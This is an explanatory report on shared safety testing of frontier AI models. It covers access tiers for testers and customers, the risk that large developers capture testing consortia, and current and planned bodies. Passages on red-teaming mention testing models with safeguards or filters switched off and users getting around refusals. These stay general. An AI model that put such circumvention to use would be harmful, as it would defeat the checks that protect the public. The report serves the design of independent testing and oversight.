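# Shared safety testing of frontier AI: setting access tiers and preventing capture by powerful members

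## What a testing consortium does, and which ones exist

A testing consortium is a standing body in which several organizations share the safety testing of frontier AI, or the rules for that testing. Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose models, and a frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near that level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Testers look for capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as practical help with a biological weapon or with breaking into computer networks, and for ways around developers' safeguards. Developers do much of this work in-house, while government institutes and evaluators do some of it. Evaluators are outside organizations that test a developer's models or examine its safety practices.

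A testing consortium depends on developers for money, technical knowledge and access to their models, but its job is to find fault with those models. The standing risk is capture, meaning a lasting shift of the consortium's rules or decisions toward the interests of some members and away from its stated public purpose. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Winning one argument about one test doesn't count as capture, but it would be capture if a developer's in-house test happened to make its own models look better than they are and remained the shared test for years because nobody else had the staff to write an alternative.

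### Why share testing at all

Without a common body, developers, evaluators and governments deal with one another separately, and each pair needs its own contract, security check and technical set-up. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) diagrammed these relationships in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*. For example, eight developers, six evaluators and three governments make 8 × 6 + 8 × 3 + 6 × 3 = 90 pairs. If they all deal with one intermediary instead, there are only 17 relationships. This reduces the work only if the parties accept the intermediary's results, since a government that insists on repeating every test has just added another relationship. Running all 17 relationships through one office also gives the parties a reason to try to control it.

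People who can do the work are also scarce. A non-exhaustive table by Gruetzemacher and colleagues listed six publicly known third-party evaluators of large-scale AI risk as of September 2023. Only one, the Alignment Research Center, had named developers among its partners (Anthropic and OpenAI), and the partners of four were unknown. The field has grown since, but the concern remains. In September 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), industry insiders doubted that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's own testing office, had the expertise and funding to examine the newest models properly. Companies that plan to set up an alternative have an interest in that judgment, which is a reason to give it somewhat less weight.

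Evaluators also need a shared protocol to make their results comparable, because a score depends on both the model and how the tester ran the test, including which tools the model had, how long it could work, and how many attempts counted. For example, if a model completes a hacking task in 20% of single attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Two honest evaluators could publish these different figures for the same model, and a regulator with a danger threshold of 50% would draw opposite conclusions from them unless a shared protocol specified which figure to use.

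The Virology Capabilities Test is a working example of a shared testing tool. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, built it with a grant from an industry-backed research fund. Its 322 questions, many with original micrographs and photographs, cover troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), the test is open to developers' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers, so any of them can put the same questions to different models. Access to test questions may also have to be restricted: a second grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, and at the end of 2025 these were still awaiting a review of whether publishing them would itself be hazardous.

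Shared testing could also improve incentives. A developer that hires its own evaluator has reason to prefer a quick and lenient one, and an evaluator that hopes for another contract has reason to oblige. Having a shared body act as an intermediary can weaken these incentives, but if the same developers fund that body, it may face the same pressure to be lenient.

### Tiers for testers and tiers for customers

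An access tier is a defined level of access to models, information and staff, with conditions for entry and duties for those admitted. At a low tier, a tester might send questions to the finished product, as any user can. At a higher tier, the tester might get the model with its safeguards switched off, read internal safety documents and question the engineers. In return, the tester would accept tighter security and a duty to report its findings.

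Developers use similar language for a different task, deciding which customers may use a dangerous capability. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing both restrict advanced capabilities through identity checks, monitoring and the option to revoke access, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. Each company sets its own criteria for whom to trust and when to revoke access.

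The two sorts of tier serve different purposes, and a consortium should separate them in its written rules. A bank that wants to find weaknesses in its own network needs a strong model and very little else, and it has no duty to report on whether the safeguards hold. A tester needs that duty, and also needs to know how the developer trained the model, but may have no productive use for the model itself. If the rules don't distinguish the two, a developer can cite a hundred trusted customers as proof of outside scrutiny when none of them had the means or obligation to look for faults.

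Customer access tiers show why a consortium must be able to check the conditions it sets for testers. In June 2026, a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. An international consortium that sorts its testers by nationality or employer would need a way to verify those details in place beforehand. Otherwise, it could only grant or suspend access for everyone at once.

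### The power that comes with each task

A testing consortium may write test methods, run tests, accredit evaluators or collect incident reports. Most do only some of these, and the choice matters for capture because each task gives whoever controls it a different kind of influence.

Whoever writes a consortium's testing methods decides what counts as dangerous and, less visibly, which risks go untested. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed in 2023 that the outside evaluators working with frontier developers seemed to study only extreme risks and neglect other society-wide harms. Setting thresholds gives similar power, because moving a threshold changes which products need extra testing. In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, published a brief on when a model's biological capabilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards, and presented it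 as an emerging industry consensus. Writing methods and thresholds is slow, technical work, and control over it tends to go to whoever can lend the most expert drafters.

Running the tests gives a consortium power over what is known about a system. If a release has to wait for a result, the testers also control the release date. They see the unreleased products of competing firms as well. Testing is also the expensive part of the work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that the United States create an organization to test the most powerful systems before release. He wrote that the money would "likely mostly come from industry", because the body would have to attract top technical talent and pay for large-scale computing. If he is right about the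 cost, the bodies that do the most testing will depend most on funding from the firms they test.

An accrediting body decides which evaluators may work in the field. If it refuses to accredit a strict evaluator, it removes that evaluator from every developer's list without having to dispute its findings. If it accredits too freely, developers can choose lenient evaluators. Both failures are hard to see from outside because the visible record contains only tests that accredited evaluators ran according to the rules.

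Pooling incident reports looks like the mildest function because it doesn't force anyone to change a product, but it gives members early knowledge of new ways around safeguards and of rivals' near misses. Outsiders learn of these only if members pass them on. Some secrecy is sensible. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum proposed three levels for sharing the results of biological safety tests: public, limited to trusted expert networks, and private. These levels address a real hazard, but they also mean that the firms under test help decide which results the public never sees.

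When one body writes the test, licenses the tester and receives the incident reports, hardly anyone outside it has both the standing and the information to notice a bad test.

### The 2023 design

Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed putting nearly all of these tasks into one organization. Their proposal was an early design for such a body and is still useful for judging later ones. They called the existing arrangement "untenable and, frankly, dangerous" and listed its faults: too few kinds of evaluator, too little independence among them, misdirected effort, barriers to sharing knowledge, races to the bottom, and doubt about whether evaluation could scale up with the models.

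Their remedy was an international consortium of developers and outside evaluators. It would prioritize evaluations, delegate them to evaluators, accredit those evaluators and protect their independence. It would use the results to produce standards. It would also help manage responsible scaling policies, which are developers' published commitments to match safeguards to capabilities, and coordinate the response to alarming evaluation results. Coordinating a response goes well beyond measurement, since it could mean several competing companies changing their plans because of one result.

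The paper also describes an early disagreement over who should test what. Researchers at AI developers, including Laura Weidinger and colleagues, had argued in the same year that the companies should mainly test capabilities themselves, while outside parties studied effects on society. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wanted third parties to test the model's capabilities, people's interactions with it, and its wider effects. They added that readers might see the other proposal as an attempt by the labs to shed responsibility. The developers' side has a fair practical case, because their staff know the models best and already have access to them. But outsiders would then get the questions that take longest to answer, while the companies kept those that affect upcoming releases.

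The plan ended by proposing to gather comments, do more research, hold workshops, write a final proposal, raise the money, and found the body. Three years later, the functions planned for that body are divided among several organizations with different members and very different budgets.

### The bodies at work and the one on the drawing board

The consortium with the broadest membership is run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. It began in February 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, after an executive order by President Biden. More than 200 participants joined at the start, including Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, according to Government Technology's *National AI Safety Institute Consortium Takes Shape*. Its task was to bring them together to develop methods and standards for measuring AI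 safety, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Joins USAISI Consortium as a Founding Member*. In November 2026, organizations were again announcing their participation. The consortium does not evaluate commercial products, according to one member.

The consortium writes testing methods and leaves the testing of products to others. It is too large for any single company to dominate by numbers, but member counts can understate a company's influence because associations can join too. In 2024, Microsoft was a member itself and was also represented through the Frontier Model Forum, which it had helped to found. Still, a developer has limited reason to capture the consortium, because nobody has to use its methods.

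The Frontier Model Forum, at the other extreme, has six members. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to its *Publications* page. Under the criteria on its *Membership* page, a firm must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must also publish guidelines for evaluating and mitigating their risks, have review processes that may delay or suspend a release, and commit to at least three years of financial support. The Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so the standard rises automatically as the field advances.

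Member fees fund the Forum, and an operating board of members' representatives oversees it, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page. The board listed in the 2025 annual report had one person from each of the six member firms, most with policy or public-affairs titles, and nobody from outside those firms. Revenue was $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. The report doesn't give the fee per member. If all the 2025 revenue came from equal fees, each firm would have paid $500,000, which is very little for companies of this size and far too little for large-scale testing.

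The Forum needs less, because its workstreams do not include testing its members' models. It publishes guidance, including technical reports on capability assessment and third-party assessment, and runs an information exchange. In March 2025, its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, such as ways to bypass safeguards; threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

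The Forum also funds test development through the AI Safety Fund, which has $12 million from the Forum's four founding companies and several philanthropic donors. The fund started in late 2023 under an outside manager, the Meridian Institute. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was winding down, and the Forum took over the fund. That November it awarded the second round of grants, more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients. As a result, a body with only developers on its board now chooses which outside researchers get this money, though nothing suggests that the developers sought this role or have misused it.

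Evaluators have their own group, the AI Evaluator Forum, which sets out conditions for outside testing. In the open standards system, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited industry, government, academia and civil society to help write a consensus framework for managing frontier risks.

The most ambitious of these bodies is still a plan. On September 15, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and a hoped-for launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. SAFA is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organization that oversees US brokerage firms. A self-regulatory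 organization is an industry body that makes and enforces rules for its members, sometimes under a government supervisor. Unlike FINRA, SAFA as planned would have no government supervisor.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the version of the standards body the three companies first wanted stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese-language account on the business site Wallstreetcn, adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House then told the three companies to reach agreement within the industry before the government went any further.

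李 also gives the fullest list of intended functions. SAFA would support third-party tests before a model's release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and certify independent auditors. It would also set the benchmarks that decide which models need evaluation. These functions cover most of the 2023 design. One large difference is that three developers are drawing up SAFA, whereas Gruetzemacher and colleagues wanted evaluators to be members.

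The working group had not decided how membership in SAFA would work, whether SAFA should run tests itself, or how it would divide the work with CAISI, which already tests some models. Meta and many developers of open-source models would probably stay outside the first round of evaluations, but could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. They would then face rules they had no part in writing. The chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere has already accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel". Stan notes that nobody has set out what enforcement powers SAFA would have.

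Another difficulty is that the field is so small that the people best qualified to advise a certifier of auditors often work for an evaluator, a developer or the government's own testing office. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, whom 李 describes as both a board member of the OpenAI Foundation and an adviser to CAISI. Some people on the list had not yet heard from the group, so they may never become advisers. Almost all of these details come from a single news story with unnamed sources.

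AI companies may also hire auditors before SAFA has certified any, or even exists. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord. It calls for outside assessment of their safety practices and, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, for regular meetings among the companies to establish standards. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in early December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31. If SAFA has not certified any auditors by then, the companies would choose their first ones on their own terms, and a later certification scheme would have to approve or undo those choices.

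None of these bodies publishes what each member pays, so this report uses an invented one, the example consortium, for its calculations. Three large developers each pay it $30 million a year and five small ones each pay $2 million a year, for a total of $100 million. The large developers therefore supply 90% of its budget, and each pays three times as much as the five small ones combined.

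## How a powerful member can gain control

The three large developers in the hypothetical consortium pay 90% of its budget, which gives them power over it. But a member can also gain control by setting the agenda, supplying the experts, hiring away the staff, defining which risks matter, or withholding its models. Designers need to identify all of these routes before writing any rules, because a safeguard against one can leave the others open. For example, a cap on contributions doesn't limit the influence of a member that lends the consortium half its engineers.

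### Why a few large interests tend to win

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it works mainly for their benefit. One of his examples was the US quota on oil imports, which raised the cost of petroleum products to Americans by at least $5 billion a year. That was about $25 for each of roughly 200 million people, too little to make most of them study the quota system or campaign against it. The few oil companies that gained each had a great deal at stake. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler took this reasoning from Mancur Olson, who had explained why a small group of producers organizes more easily than a large number of consumers.

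A testing consortium has the same imbalance. If a test delays a product by a month, the developer knows what the delay costs and can send lawyers and engineers to the meeting about it. The people the test protects are spread across the world, and most of them will never hear of the test.

Stigler also showed how an industry can use a technical rule against its rivals. By the early 1930s every US state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, and so did not compete with the trains, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more. Stigler found looser weight limits in states where farmers owned more trucks, roads were better, and railroads carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks. These three factors explained about half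 of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. A large developer could use a capability threshold in AI testing against its rivals in a similar way.

Stigler's theory fits a voluntary consortium less well in two respects. He was writing about the state, whose special resource is the power to coerce. A consortium without that power is worth much less to capture until governments, insurers or customers rely on its results. He also found that small firms had more weight in politics than in the market: the smallest refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest 3.8%. Politicians have reasons to please many small firms, but a consortium funded by its members' fees has no voters to please and may give large firms more weight instead.

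Stigler stated his thesis too broadly, as ProMarket noted in an otherwise admiring essay fifty years later. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that his article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although it is now a standard reference on the subject.

### What a claim of capture has to prove

Because the theory makes capture look so likely, people often allege it on thin evidence. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) gives an example from 1892. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He wrote that the commission overseeing the railroads could be very useful to them and would come to share their views as it grew older. Scholars have repeatedly cited the letter as evidence that the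 railroads captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it only records one interested observer's prediction.

They make a similar objection to an argument by the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who observed in 1992 that large firms stopped asking for changes to a workplace standard on cotton dust once they had complied with it. He presumed they had come to value the standard because the cost of compliance kept newcomers out. That may be right, but inertia, public support for the standard, or the general difficulty of changing US policy could also explain why nobody challenged it.

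Carpenter and Moss set a much stricter test. In *What is regulatory capture?*, a Brookings review of their book, Philip Wallach explains that anyone who alleges capture must first specify what would serve the public interest, then show that the regulator abandoned it at the industry's behest. Wallach calls this definition "exceptionally demanding" and reports that Carpenter and Moss doubt whether any single case meets it without controversy. They thought the Civil Aeronautics Board of the early 1970s, which regulated US airlines, came closest. Stigler had used the same agency as an example because it had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

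A testing consortium can make capture easier to prove, or disprove, by writing down its public purpose at the start. "To promote responsible AI" is too vague, since almost any decision would fit it. "To find out before release whether a model gives practical help with a biological weapon" is better, because an outsider can compare it with what the consortium tested. Large members will probably want to help write the purpose, so a designer should settle the wording before they have much to lose.

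Capture also comes in degrees. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter distinguish weak capture, in which regulation serves the public less well than it could but still does more good than harm, from strong capture, in which it does net harm. They suspect that most regulatory systems suffer from some weak capture and that strong capture is far less common. A consortium that avoids a few embarrassing tests but still finds dangerous flaws that nobody else looks for is worth repairing. If its approval reassures governments about models it has barely examined, closing the consortium is worth considering, because the public might be better off without it. However, ProMarket argues that capture alone rarely justifies dismantling a whole system of regulation.

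### What interviews and news reports reveal

Most research on AI companies' influence concerns government policy, and its findings only partly apply to testing bodies. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, held in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States and Europe. The interviewer showed them a table of ways industry can influence policy, asked them to add any missing ones, and then asked which mattered most for AI.

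| Channel of influence | Interviews naming it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information policymakers get | 9 |
| Status of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Only one of the experts interviewed mentioned procedural obstruction, such as delaying the work of a standards body, and only one mentioned overwhelming officials with information. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured US AI policy. When they described what capture would look like, most worried about weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, the outcome Stigler emphasized, and one of those three doubted that regulatory barriers mattered when a training run costs a billion dollars.

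These numbers show how many experts considered a channel important. They don't measure how often companies used it, whether it changed a decision, or whether the public lost anything as a result. The sample was not random, and it excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, who might have described the same meetings differently. The table may also have prompted some answers. No expert thought that companies were trying to gain control through the structure of regulatory bodies, but few such bodies existed for AI in early 2024.

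In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms that can lead to capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. They took 25 of the articles from a collection they had shared among themselves, and 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits and the negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Two people coded each article independently. Their labels matched exactly for 21 articles, overlapped for 44, and had nothing in common for 35. The pairs then discussed their disagreements and kept only the labels that both accepted, which left 249 instances of the mechanisms.

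Not all 249 are cases of capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. Many of the mechanisms are attempts at influence, such as lobbying, which count whether or not they succeed. Others are ways of breaking the law. The frequencies also depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' own collection but only 3% of the Reuters sample. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

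The list of mechanisms is more useful to a designer than the counts of how often each one appeared. One is "standard setting in consortia", defined as using a favorable consortium to dictate standards or practices without other relevant stakeholders. It was not among the ten most frequent mechanisms, which together made up half of all instances. Still, the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would come close to fitting the definition if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote its rules by themselves.

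Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, in which powerful organizations use safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites him for three reasons why AI is especially susceptible to it: the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. A testing consortium may be even more exposed than a government agency, because it studies the newest models, which outsiders know least about, and depends on the developers' money. These are good reasons to expect capture, but they don't show that it has happened anywhere.

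### Setting the agenda and supplying the experts

If a consortium's members propose thirty studies and the staff have time for ten, whoever ranks the proposals has a lot of power before anyone votes on a result. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees, a policy executive at a European think tank, said that the earliest stage of lawmaking might be the most important because it determines what the draft looks like. A large developer can take advantage of that stage by arriving with a finished draft based on its own practices. A former congressional staffer said this appeals to a company because it avoids the cost of changing its practices, while its competitors have to match them. A developer that succeeds at this has less need to pack the committee with friendly votes, a tactic known from other standards bodies.

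The large developer's draft may well be the best available, but the consortium can't tell unless it has another to compare it with.

Expertise gives a member power over the tests. Suppose a model does badly on a safeguard test and its developer replies that the test software was faulty. The developer may be right, but if only its own engineers can check, the consortium has to take their word for it. The former congressional staffer compared arguing with AI companies over technical details to arguing about strategy with the military, which has more statistics and more ability to produce them. Companies can also decide which facts to disclose. An interviewee pointed out that OpenAI published less about GPT-4 than about earlier models.

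Bringing in outside experts helps only if they are independent. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complains in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* that companies such as Scale AI set or helped set many validation standards at the British and American government safety institutes. Such collaboration leaves fewer people who could criticize the standards from outside, whether or not the standards are good. Universities have a similar problem, because academics often need the companies' computing power to study large models. One AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues about asking a small circle of people who were very critical of corporate influence at a conference how many had ever had ties to DeepMind, and a large share had. A consortium seeking independent advisers will recruit from much the same group of people.

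### Shaping what counts as a risk

A developer can improve its results without changing its model by persuading the consortium to choose measures on which the model already does well. For example, a test that counts how often a model refuses dangerous questions favors developers whose models refuse readily, even if a patient user can get around the refusals in an afternoon. The AI ethics researcher saw a similar problem in companies' emphasis on demographic diversity in generated text and images. Diversity is easy to measure, but measuring it misses most of what the researcher considered harmful, such as AI's effects on jobs and economic inequality.

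Powerful members can also bias testing toward strictness. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies an old theory about Baptists and bootleggers to AI. Both groups gained from restrictions on legal alcohol sales, the Baptists because they thought drinking was wrong and the bootleggers because the restrictions removed their competition. In R Street's account, AI safety advocates are the Baptists, whose sincere concerns give cover to companies that want rules to burden their rivals. In a testing consortium, large developers might therefore press for expensive tests of openly released models, which compete with their own paid products.

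That would give them a motive, but the risks of open models would still be real. A rule can protect the public and favor large firms at the same time. The Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's example that the US requirement to prove new drugs safe and effective may do good on balance, but large, established firms can bear the cost far better than small innovators can. To identify capture, a designer therefore has to ask who gains from a test, whether it detects the danger it is meant to detect, and whether a cheaper test would do so equally well.

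### Hiring the staff and withholding the models

Wei and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about how much the "revolving door", the movement of staff between government and industry, mattered for AI. Two thought it was not yet a major issue. Others expected it to become one once AI regulations existed, because the people who wrote the first rules would have connections that companies want. One of their examples was a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. This is suggestive, but as Carpenter and Moss would say, it is far from proof that the aide's move changed anything.

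In a consortium, a tester who hopes to work for a developer may soften a report about its model even if no one has offered a job. If a developer hires the person who designed a biology test, it also learns which dangers the test misses, and the consortium loses the person best able to fix it. A long ban on testers joining developers would reduce both problems but make it harder for the consortium to recruit. Wei and colleagues warn that governments have to balance such limits against their need for people who understand the industry, and a consortium competing for the same few specialists is even less able to impose strict limits.

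A developer's most direct form of control is access to its model. A refusal would attract attention, so a developer is more likely to give access late, for a short time, or to a version that differs from the one it will release. A tester who gets three days may honestly report finding no serious flaw, and readers may take this as a sign that the model is safe. Developers can put the same pressure on any evaluator they hire, but in a consortium one member's delay can hold up results that every other member and several governments are waiting for.

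Developers may also have respectable reasons for withholding access. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) describes Google's response to a consultation on the EU's AI Act. Google argued that developers should prioritize technologies that protect privacy, and noted that this would make it difficult to give regulators the direct access to datasets that the draft law required. Protecting personal data is a real benefit, but here it also became an argument against inspection. A testing consortium will hear similar arguments about security and trade secrets. Some will be correct, so someone other than the developer must be able to judge them.

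### The exit threat

A member can combine several of these kinds of pressure by threatening to leave with its money, seconded staff and models. This threat is stronger from a large developer than from a small one. In the invented example consortium, the departure of one large developer would remove $30 million of the $100 million budget, compared with $2 million for a small developer. The consortium would also lose all testing of the departing developer's models, and a small developer's models are probably less capable.

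The threat grows as members leave:

| Who leaves the invented consortium | Money lost | Share of the budget at that point | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small developer | $2 million | 2% | $98 million |
| All five small developers | $10 million | 10% | $90 million |
| First large developer | $30 million | 30% | $70 million |
| Second large developer | $30 million | 43% | $40 million |
| Third large developer | $30 million | 75% | $10 million |

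The last three rows show successive steps, and all five small developers stay throughout. Replacing the first large developer's money could make matters worse. If the other two large developers covered the gap, each would pay $45 million and supply 45% of the budget. If the five small developers covered it, each would pay $8 million, four times as much as before.

A threat to leave doesn't have to be very believable to work. Suppose the invented consortium's director thinks there is a 10% chance that a large developer would leave over a proposed test. The expected loss is 0.1 × $30 million, or $3 million a year. A small developer that was certain to leave would cost only $2 million. A director who looked only at the budget would therefore worry more about the small chance of losing the large developer than about the certain loss of the small one.

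If a developer leaves, a government or a foundation could replace $30 million in funding, but nobody else can provide the developer's unreleased models. Long financial commitments, such as the three years that the Frontier Model Forum requires of its members, therefore solve only part of the problem, because a developer could keep paying but stop sharing its models.

Leaving also hurts the developer. It loses its say over the rules and its early warning of incidents at other companies, and it may have to explain to customers and governments why it no longer wants outside testing. How much this deters it from leaving depends on how much buyers or regulators rely on the consortium's results. A member of a voluntary consortium can leave whenever its commitments expire, whereas an airline couldn't resign from the Civil Aeronautics Board. Birhane and colleagues note that AI companies have also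 put pressure on government regulators by withholding their services from a jurisdiction.

Wei and colleagues left private threats out of their discussion because they considered them less relevant to the United States, so their interviews are little help in judging how common such threats are. In a consortium, a powerful member may not even have to make a threat. Staff who know which members provide the money may drop a test before anyone objects to it, leaving no email or vote for an investigator to find.

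### Telling influence from capture

Developers can fairly reply that a member can have influence without capturing the consortium. Wei and colleagues agree that influence is not capture, and call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, especially when it gives regulators technical knowledge they lack. A consortium that ignored its largest members would write worse tests. Those members might also win most technical arguments because they were right more often.

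To tell useful influence from capture, an observer should first compare a decision with the consortium's written purpose. The public interest is too contested to be the standard, because Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 goals for regulating AI. The observer should then find out what persuaded the consortium. Suppose a developer shows that a tenth of the answers in a virology test's answer key are wrong. Correcting them may raise the developer's score, but this is useful influence because the test becomes more accurate for every model and any virologist can check the correction. Suppose instead that the developer asks the consortium to drop the test, offers no evidence against it, and mentions that next year's contribution is under review. If the consortium agrees and the test stays dropped, the developer has captured that part of the consortium's work.

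Many real disputes would fall somewhere between these cases. A developer might say that a test takes six weeks and should apply only above a higher capability threshold, which its own next model would fall just below. Its complaint about the delay could still be justified. An observer could ask whether the consortium got an estimate of how long the test takes from anyone else, whether it would have accepted the same evidence from a small member, and whether it reconsidered the threshold once a faster test became available. The answers may not settle an individual case, but if the consortium keeps relaxing tests for the same few members, on evidence that only those members can check, capture becomes a much better explanation than persuasion. To see such a pattern, an outsider needs a record of who proposed each change, what evidence they gave, and who objected.

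## Setting the access tiers and deciding who qualifies

A developer can weaken a safety test by limiting how much of its model the tester sees, even if it never disputes the results. A consortium can remove much of that power by writing its access tiers before any developer is under pressure to meet a release date. Its committee should start with what a test has to find out. If it starts by asking what developers are willing to share, the tiers will reflect what they already share, and the committee will then look for tests that fit.

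### From a question to a written tier

Suppose a developer claims that its new model is no danger to company networks. Testing that claim requires a question that a result can settle, such as "With its safeguards off, can the model break into this simulated company network within eight hours?" A designer can work out from this question what a tester will need, whereas no result would settle "Is the model safe?" *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside evaluators to decide why they are testing, then define exactly what they want to measure, and only then choose a test. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, Japan, Kenya and the United States. It covers automatically graded tests and leaves out attempts to get around safeguards, but the same order of steps suits both.

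The designer then looks for the least access a tester needs to answer the question. For the network test, a tester needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and enough computing power to run it many times. The tester doesn't need a copy of the weights, the learned numbers needed to run the model elsewhere. Checking whether the developer trained the model on the test's questions might require records of the training data but no use of the model.

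The minimum access a tester needs is often more than a customer gets. The forum post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* explains that if a tester with somewhat deeper access than users can't get anything dangerous out of a model, users probably can't either. A tester with only ordinary access may fail because they were less persistent than some future user.

Access tiers for customers need a different rule from tiers for testers. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose judging an AI system by its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its declared use and safety record, then restricting it according to whichever of these gives the highest tier. That caution is reasonable for customers, but a tester should get the lowest tier that gives enough access to answer the test question. Toh and Jain also treat auditors' access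 as a separate class.

The next factor is the harm that would follow if the access leaked. Naming specific harms makes it easier to choose a safeguard than referring only to "security". *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the US government agency NTIA, separates three risks: legal liability for researchers, loss of developers' trade secrets and misuse controls, and exposure of people whose personal data a tester sees. The size of the harm also varies greatly. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without safeguards indefinitely, whereas a developer can usually repair the damage if a way around one filter leaks.

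Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also need privacy, to protect the test questions they have held back. A developer that saw those questions could train its next model on them, which would raise the model's score even if it were no safer.

Each safeguard should address a harm on that list. To guard against theft of the weights, the developer can keep the model on its own servers and have the tester work through a controlled connection. A confidentiality agreement lets the developer sue a tester who breaches it, but it doesn't stop a hacker. Safeguards can also spoil a test, for example by preventing the tester from running its own software. The designer then has to find another form of access that still lets the tester answer the question.

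The committee should write the tier only after that. The text should state which questions justify the tier, what testers may see and do, who may enter, what they must do in return, how long they get, and who can suspend them. It should be clear enough that two officials reading it separately would reach the same decision about the same applicant.

### The separate parts of access

A developer can announce "full access" and still withhold something essential to testing. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time for testing. A consortium should add two more items to this list, contact with the developer's staff and the right to see other members' results.

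Depth of access ranges from black-box to white-box. A black-box tester sends prompts and reads outputs. Charnock and colleagues also count access to several non-public versions of the model as black-box, including one without safety training, early versions saved during training, and one with its input and output filters turned off. A black-box tester may also see the model's raw reasoning, which is the text it produces before it answers. A grey-box tester sees some internal signals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and can train the model further on chosen data. A white-box tester has full access to the internal signals and can set the goal of that further training.

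Deeper access can make rare behavior easier to find. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a black-box tester could easily run 1,000 attempts and miss it. A tester who can see the model's output probabilities may be able to estimate the chance of that answer directly. But researchers have also used these probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture, which is why developers guard them.

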